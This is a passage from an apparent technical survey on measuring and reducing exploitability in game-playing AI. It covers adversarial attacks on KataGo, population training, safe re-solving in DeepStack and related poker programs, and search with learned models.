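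For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-play program. In chess, the attacker beat a version of the victim from an early stage of training. It failed against every version with at least twice as much training, probably because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Those later versions were still beatable, since even the final program lost to the higher levels of Stockfish, an ordinary chess program.

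The attacker succeeded in Go however much the victim searched, but the exploit took significantly longer to find when the victim searched more. The exploit relied on how computers score the game. The attacker led the victim to a nearly full board where the victim's network predicted a certain win, and the victim then passed and lost. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the victim the win.

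### Exploiters with a fixed budget

A simpler method is to train an ordinary learning algorithm against a frozen copy of the victim for a fixed amount of training. *NashDreamer*, which trains agents partly on games simulated by a learned model of the rules, used this test for two games too large for exact measurement, 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 5 × 5 board. For each seat, ten attackers trained with PPO for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the longest training run for a victim. The most successful attacker in each seat set the bound. The table averages the two seats, so its figures are half the published sums.

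| Game and training method | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent with learned model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Goofspiel, regularized Nash dynamics | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Goofspiel, regularized Nash dynamics with learned model | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Battleship, magnetic mirror descent | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
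| Battleship, magnetic mirror descent with learned model | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Battleship, regularized Nash dynamics | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Battleship, regularized Nash dynamics with learned model | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Tripling the training lowered the bound for every method, by between 3% and 64%. This is encouraging for learned agents, but the attackers still had only 3,000 steps to find weaknesses. The better-trained agents may have had smaller weaknesses, or ones that take longer to find.

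When the budget is too small, a low bound can reflect weak attackers. For the best Goofspiel agent, averaging over the ten attackers instead of taking the most successful one cuts the bound from 0.08 to 0.05. In two of this agent's ten training runs, the average attacker did worse against the agent than a copy of the agent would. A best response does at least as well as a copy, so the average attacker in those runs was weaker than a best response. *NashDreamer* flags such cases automatically, but the check catches only obvious failures, since an attacker can beat the copy's result and still miss most of what a best response would win.

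### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and search. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

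Wang and colleagues started their attacker against easier opponents, which avoided the problem that had stopped the chess attacker. Their attacker first played early versions of KataGo that searched little or not at all. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained another attacker.

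This attacker learned the *cyclic attack*, in which it lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, then captures the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, the attacker still won 72%. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, these results put KataGo's exploitability at no less than 0.94 at the first setting and 0.44 at the second.

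Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Do defences make attacks impossible or just more expensive?

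Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

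The attackers' share of computation in this table includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from.

| Victim | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Positions searched per move | Attacker's share of that computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
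| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defended versions of KataGo easily beat the original attacker, but lost to new attackers that used variants of the same trick. Between June 2022 and May 2024, KataGo's total training nearly doubled. The total computation behind the successful attacker rose by about 65%, but remained about a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo. Adapting an existing attacker to the May 2024 version took only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of that version's training.

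KataGo would still have been exploitable without its weakness to the cyclic attack. An attacker trained from an early checkpoint, from before the cyclic attack emerged, learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a position where the rules then stop it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. It did much worse when KataGo searched more.

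The nine rounds of training gave better protection. Each new defender soon beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games, and the final attacker needed 26% of the victim's computation. The training also weakened the program in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with equal search.

One attacker's failure against this program could easily have been mistaken for proof that the program was safe. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 81% of games when the victim searched 512 positions per move, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the victim searched 4,096. Another attacker, trained for 7,337 GPU-days, won 59% of games against the same victim at 4,096 positions. A winning strategy therefore existed at that setting, and the first attacker had stopped improving because of its own limits.

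The vision transformer lost too, so the type of network isn't the main cause. The 467% figure for the attacker's computation relative to the victim's is misleading here, because the victim had little training and most of the attacker's computation went into the earlier attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the computation used to train the victim.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder but not impossible. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be sufficient. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

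Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the program never meets an opponent that plays differently. Abstractions in limit hold'em had a similar problem. The defence isn't inherently difficult, since amateurs can defend against all of these attacks once they understand them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as policy-space response oracles, which train against a population of strategies, might find and eliminate such attacks.

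### Training against a population of opponents

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared several population methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. One was league training, in which some agents train specifically to beat the main agent. The simplest alternative trained two PPO agents against each other. To test each method, Ding froze its highest-rated agent and trained PPO exploiters against it until they stopped improving.

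League training took about 14 times as many steps as training the two PPO agents and produced much stronger players. Based on their ratings, the best league agents should beat the best agents from the simpler method in more than 90% of games. But exploiters won 94% of games against the league agents from either side of the screen, compared with 96% and 91% against the simpler method's agents. Agents trained with policy-space response oracles did little better, with exploiters winning 97% and 88% of games against them.

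These agents were only about as good as the game's built-in opponents, so they provide little evidence about superhuman programs. But they show that a large improvement in ordinary strength can leave exploitability almost unchanged, even when the training includes dedicated attackers.

### More search in a card game

Search lowered the attackers' win rate in Go, and a study suggests it has a similar benefit in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game in which players build decks and battle with hidden cards. ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition, uses a neural network without search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) reproduced an earlier attack on ByteRL and then repeated it against an agent that searches.

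Rubin's agent uses networks that imitate the play of existing programs. To choose a move, it plans its whole turn, samples possible hands and decks for the opponent, simulates the opponent's next turn, and averages the results. The method is "unsound" because it analyses each sample as if both players could see all the cards, so it may not approach an equilibrium even with unlimited computation.

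| Victim | Win rate against ByteRL | Final win rate of the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled deals | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled deals | 56.6% | 69.3% |

ByteRL and the agent with 16 samples are about equally strong in ordinary matches, but the exploiter did 28 percentage points better against ByteRL than against the agent. Rubin attributes the difference to search. However, Rubin didn't attack the agent's own network without search, so the network might explain part of the difference. The comparison between 16 and 64 samples is also uncertain, because there was only one attack per victim. Rubin also didn't attack the strongest version of the agent, which uses up to 384 samples.

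Networks with 2.5 million and 10 million parameters won about equally often, while training on four times as much data raised the win rate by 8 percentage points for both sizes. These results come from ordinary matches between imitation-trained agents, and Rubin didn't test whether larger networks were harder to exploit.

### Superhuman Stratego without an exploiter test

In 2025, Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, a low-cost Stratego program that surpassed the best human players, which earlier industrial research costing millions of dollars had failed to do. Ataraxos also uses search during play. Its training limits both the size of each update and how far the strategy moves from a reference, and keeps these two limits in the right proportion throughout. Its success shows how quickly the cost of strong play can fall, but the article on Ataraxos reports no test against a trained exploiter.

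The closest substitute was the 20-game match that Ataraxos won against the top player, Pim Niemeijer. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 games against it. These games are good tests of whether a strong human can find a weakness quickly, but they involve far less searching than the attacks on KataGo, which used thousands of GPU-days.

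Training an exploiter against Ataraxos looks affordable. An ordinary reinforcement-learning exploiter only needs to play games, and one with the same budget as Ataraxos would also cost a few thousand dollars, at least if it played against the network without search. Local best response and Timbers and colleagues' method would be impractical in their original form, because they track the probability of every hidden state and Stratego has too many.

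Until someone runs that test, the Go results are a reason to be cautious about the match record. ELF OpenGo, an older Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but the cyclic attack works against it too.

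## Can near-exact solving be extended to larger games by solving them in parts?

In theory, near-exact solving can be extended to larger games by solving them in parts. A program can run CFR on the part of no-limit hold'em it has reached and use a neural network to estimate the value of everything beyond, so it doesn't need a table for the whole game. Its exploitability provably approaches zero as it computes for longer and the network's estimates become more accurate. Programs of this kind have beaten professionals at no-limit hold'em since 2016. Local best response, the look-ahead attacker that won thousands of mbb/g from earlier programs, lost to all four of these newer programs that it played in published tests. But nobody has measured these programs' exploitability in the full game, and the theorems assume that the network is accurate.

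### Why part of a game can't be solved on its own

In chess, the best move depends only on what can happen next, so a program can ignore how the position arose. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game called Coin Toss to show why ignoring this history fails when information is hidden.

Only player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin, earning $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or keep it and let player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is correct and earns $1 if it is wrong.

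Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth $0.50 to player 1 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling it, so player 1 averages zero. If the sale prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing stage is identical in both versions, but the right way to guess depends on sale prices in a branch that player 2 can no longer reach.

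Solving part of a game separately can make a player more exploitable, despite the extra computation. In Brown and Sandholm's example, player 2 has a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, and tries to improve on it by solving only the guessing stage. The blueprint includes the assumption that player 1 keeps three quarters of heads and half of tails. A coin that player 1 has kept is then heads 60% of the time, so the solver always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every head and keeping every tail, for an average of $0.75. Under the original blueprint, player 2 guessed heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeited a dollar, so player 1 could average at most $0.50.

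*Safe re-solving*, which Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published in 2014, prevents this. It gives player 1 the extra option, before the guess, of stopping and taking what the guessing stage was worth against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would stop with heads and continue with tails, and player 2 would lose every guess. In the solution of this enlarged game, player 1 can't gain by continuing with either side. If player 2 never forfeits, player 2 must therefore guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of between $0.25 and $0.50.

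Safe re-solving therefore never makes the blueprint more exploitable, but it can miss the best strategy. Guessing heads 25% of the time would let player 1 earn $0.50 with heads, which is above the limit of zero. Brown and Sandholm raise this limit by counting what the opponent gave up earlier. Player 1 passes up a $0.50 sale by keeping a coin that landed heads, so player 2 can let them earn $0.50 now without becoming more exploitable. Player 2 may then guess heads between 25% and 75% of the time, a wider range that includes the best strategy.

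### What a value network needs to know

A program that looks only a few moves ahead also needs a value for each situation where it stops. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how these values can fail to identify the equilibrium, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player picks scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and all three actions are worth zero on average. A program that looked one move ahead and used these values would therefore have no reason to prefer the equilibrium to always playing rock.

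The solution is to assign a value to the visible situation and the players' beliefs together. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards that only a referee sees. On each turn, a player announces their probabilities of folding, calling or raising with each card they might hold, and the referee uses the probabilities for the actual card to choose an action at random. Both players can then work out the probability of each card in either hand. Neither player knows anything relevant that the other doesn't, so the situation has a single value, as a chess position does.

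Brown and colleagues call this a *public belief state*. It is strategically equivalent to the original situation if both players' strategies are common knowledge, but it is much harder to evaluate. The network's input includes 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a single "action" is a list of 156 probabilities.

### Continual re-solving

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) combined safe re-solving with a network of this kind. Its program, also called DeepStack, never stores a strategy for the whole game. During play, it keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it might hold, given how it has played. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn from this point.

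1. At the start, DeepStack gives all of its own possible hands the same probability. It sets the opponent's limits to the estimated value of being dealt each hand.
2. When it has to act, it builds a tree of possible actions, usually up to the end of the betting round. The tree includes folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything.
3. It runs CFR on this tree. In each iteration, the current strategies determine the probabilities of both players' hands wherever the tree stops. The network takes these probabilities, the pot and the public cards, and returns a value for every hand of each player.
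4. As in Coin Toss, the opponent can refuse to continue with any hand and take its limit instead. This lets CFR work out which hands the opponent would bring to this point, and stops the opponent from gaining by the switch to a new strategy.
5. DeepStack draws an action from the solution. It updates the probabilities of its own hands, replaces the opponent's limits with the values the solution gives after that action, and discards the strategy.
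6. When a new public card appears, it takes the new limits from the last solution and removes hands that have become impossible. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists unchanged.

DeepStack starts each calculation from the actual pot, so it doesn't have to treat an unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes on a preset list. Making that substitution had caused earlier programs to lose heavily against local best response.

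Looking only about four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Also limiting the search to a few bets reduces it further to about 10^7, small enough for DeepStack to solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks beforehand, working backwards from the end of the hand. They solved ten million random situations from the third betting round, then used the network trained on those solutions to solve a million from the second. According to the *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, solving the third-round situations took more than 175 core-years, about a fifth of what Cepheus needed for the much smaller limit game. The second-round situations took half a GPU-year on a cluster of 20 graphics processors.

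### Which errors does more computation remove?

The supplement proves that if DeepStack re-solves d times during a hand, with T iterations of CFR each time, its exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

Here k and j depend on the game and how the program divides it. The network's error ε is the largest total error in its values for one player's possible hands, in any situation the search might use it to evaluate. As with Deep CFR, more iterations shrink only the first term, and the second shrinks only if the network becomes more accurate. Both terms grow with the number of re-solves, so a longer game needs a more accurate network.

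Schmid and colleagues prove a similar bound for Student of Games, which enlarges its tree as it searches:

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T))

D is the number of re-solves, F is the largest number of points where the tree stops and the network takes over, and N is the largest number of information sets inside the tree. U is the largest difference in value between two strategies, and A is the largest number of actions. The term with T falls only if N grows more slowly than √T. F and N can grow while the search is still adding to its tree, so the bound may not improve.

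These bounds are more encouraging than the one for Deep CFR, which multiplies the network's error by the number of information sets in the whole game. They multiply the error only by quantities that depend on the search tree and the number of re-solves. But each value has to summarise all the play that could follow, and ε is the worst-case error, so a low average error on test situations doesn't guarantee a small ε.

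Schmid and colleagues also argue that training would eventually produce correct values, given unlimited search iterations and an exponentially large memory. They imagine a network that memorises the answer for every belief state the search passes to it, starting from the end of the game and working backwards. Such a network is again a table, so the size problem remains unless a much smaller network can learn the values accurately.

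DeepStack also doesn't meet the conditions of its own theorem. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that considering only a few bet sizes voids the guarantee. The program also sets the opponent's limits from its own self-play, while the proof uses best responses. They report in the supplement that self-play values usually gave less exploitable strategies in preliminary tests on smaller games, but they don't prove that these values are safe.

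### Results in no-limit hold'em

In 2015 Claudico, a program based on abstraction, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g. At the end of 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 mbb/g after an adjustment for luck, with a margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and its estimated win rate against the eleventh was 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119.

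In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. It used an abstraction for the early part of each hand and re-solved the later part. ReBeL, from Brown and colleagues, beat a top professional in 2020 with much less built-in knowledge of poker.

ReBeL also changed how the network learns. DeepStack trained on random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random, since few of the examples resemble real play. ReBeL solves the situation it has reached, adds the resulting values to its training data, then moves to one of the points where the search stopped and repeats the process. Student of Games also generates its training examples through self-play and search.

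These victories are weak evidence about exploitability, because a person has little chance of finding a subtle weakness in a few thousand hands. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) also say in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that many of DeepStack's human opponents used strategies that were far from sound.

They rebuilt DeepStack and found that it lost to Slumbot, a program that looks up a stored strategy instead of searching. They then made a stronger version called Supremus. The table combines their results with those that Schmid and colleagues collected, and gives each program's winnings in mbb/g with the reported standard errors. The attacker in the last column could only fold or call.

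| Program | Against Slumbot | Against local best response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | 428 ± 87 |
| DeepStack, rebuilt | −63 ± 40 | 536 ± 68 |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | – |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 | 951 ± 96 |
| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 | 434 ± 9 |

The rebuilt program's loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so luck could explain it. Supremus's win is four standard errors from zero.

Local best response had won 522 mbb/g from an earlier version of Slumbot with the same restriction. It also lost to DeepStack in three other configurations, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. One of these was meant to attack the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its network. Re-solving therefore seems to have removed the weaknesses that local best response could exploit in programs based on abstraction.

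Local best response's failure to beat an agent doesn't show that the agent's exploitability is close to zero. It failed against the rebuilt DeepStack, but Slumbot, which is itself highly exploitable, apparently beat that agent. Zarick and colleagues take Supremus's larger win over local best response as a sign of lower exploitability. But whether an attacker loses by 428 or 951 mbb/g, the result shows only that it failed to find a weakness.

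Supremus is better evidence that computation improves strength. Zarick and colleagues kept the design of DeepStack's network but trained it on twice as many third-round situations and five times as many second-round ones. The network's error on unseen second-round situations fell from 0.034 to 0.011. Supremus also considered more bet sizes, used a faster variant of CFR and ran entirely on a graphics processor. It played Slumbot with all of these changes, so the match doesn't show how much each one contributed.

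### Look-ahead with a learned model

All of these programs need the rules of the game to build their search trees. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) replaces the rules with networks that predict the next situation, the legal actions and the rewards. Its program, LAMIR, also learns to sort the possible information sets in each public situation into a limited number of groups, then runs CFR+ on the resulting smaller game.

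Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability exactly in small versions of two bidding games, Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo. With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than a network trained for the same number of games with regularized Nash dynamics, the self-play method from earlier sections. In five-card Goofspiel, 30 groups are enough to give every information set its own group, but exploitability still didn't reach zero, mainly because the model predicted some rewards incorrectly.

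For larger versions of Goofspiel, where some public situations are consistent with more than 10^18 hidden states, the LAMIR paper reports only match results. LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of games against regularized Nash dynamics, depending on the number of cards and how it formed its groups. Those groups are a learned form of the buckets that made early limit hold'em programs exploitable, and CFR is guaranteed to converge with them only in some games. LAMIR also isn't designed for games with chance events such as dealing cards, so in its present form it wouldn't suit poker.

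### Reinforcement learning during play

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes an agent that keeps training its own network while it plays. The agent uses a separate network to sample hidden states that fit the current situation, plays on from them, and updates its own network, so it needs no explicit search tree. In the safe version, a small temporary network learns when the opponent would refuse to continue.

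Kubicek and colleagues tested extra training during play in small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship, starting from a weak, a medium and a strong strategy in each. The training made the weak strategies much less exploitable, but its safe version made the strongest strategies in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly more exploitable. They suggest that the training was too short to reach the solution that the theory requires, and that sampling and value estimates added noise. For near-exact solving, the result for the strongest strategies matters most, because a method that corrects large mistakes may still be too noisy to remove small ones.

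They also prove a limit on the damage when a penalty keeps the new strategy close to the old one. If the old strategy has exploitability ε, no payoff exceeds R, and the penalty has strength η, the new exploitability is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η)

With ε = 0.001, R = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 0.2, or 200 times the original exploitability. The limit applies when the agent re-solves the whole game. If it changes its strategy in only one part of the game, the damage can be greater.

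In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues again had to rely on matches to evaluate their methods. An agent that kept training during play won more than 80% of its Battleship games against one that didn't search. Their methods also did better than the one used by Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego program. Ataraxos makes only one update before each move, which limits both the possible harm and the possible gain.

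### What poker makes easy

In hold'em, each player has at most 1,326 possible private hands, no matter how long the betting has gone on. A program can therefore calculate a probability for every hand and give the full list to a network. Zarick et al. and Moravčík et al. simplified the network's input further by sorting the hands into 1,000 groups. Stratego has far too many hidden arrangements to list, and Schmid et al. describe the need to list every private state as a limitation of Student of Games.

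Programs for such games can limit themselves to the states that fit what they know. According to Kubíček and Lisý, even that set is too large to list in the bigger Goofspiel games. It also leaves out possibilities that the opponent must consider. If a poker player with two kings planned only for deals in which they hold those kings, the opponent in their calculation would respond as if it could see the kings. Safe re-solving needs extra conditions to keep its guarantee when these possibilities are left out.

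All bets in poker are also public, so DeepStack's previous search always contains the limits it needs for the next one. In Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden, the previous search may not include the current situation. Student of Games then has to go back to the last situation that the previous search did include and search forward from there.

A hand of hold'em is short and divides naturally into four betting rounds. Researchers can solve situations in the last round through to the end of the hand, train a network on the results, and then work backwards through the earlier rounds. In a long game without such stages, most training examples depend on other estimates, so errors have many more chances to accumulate.
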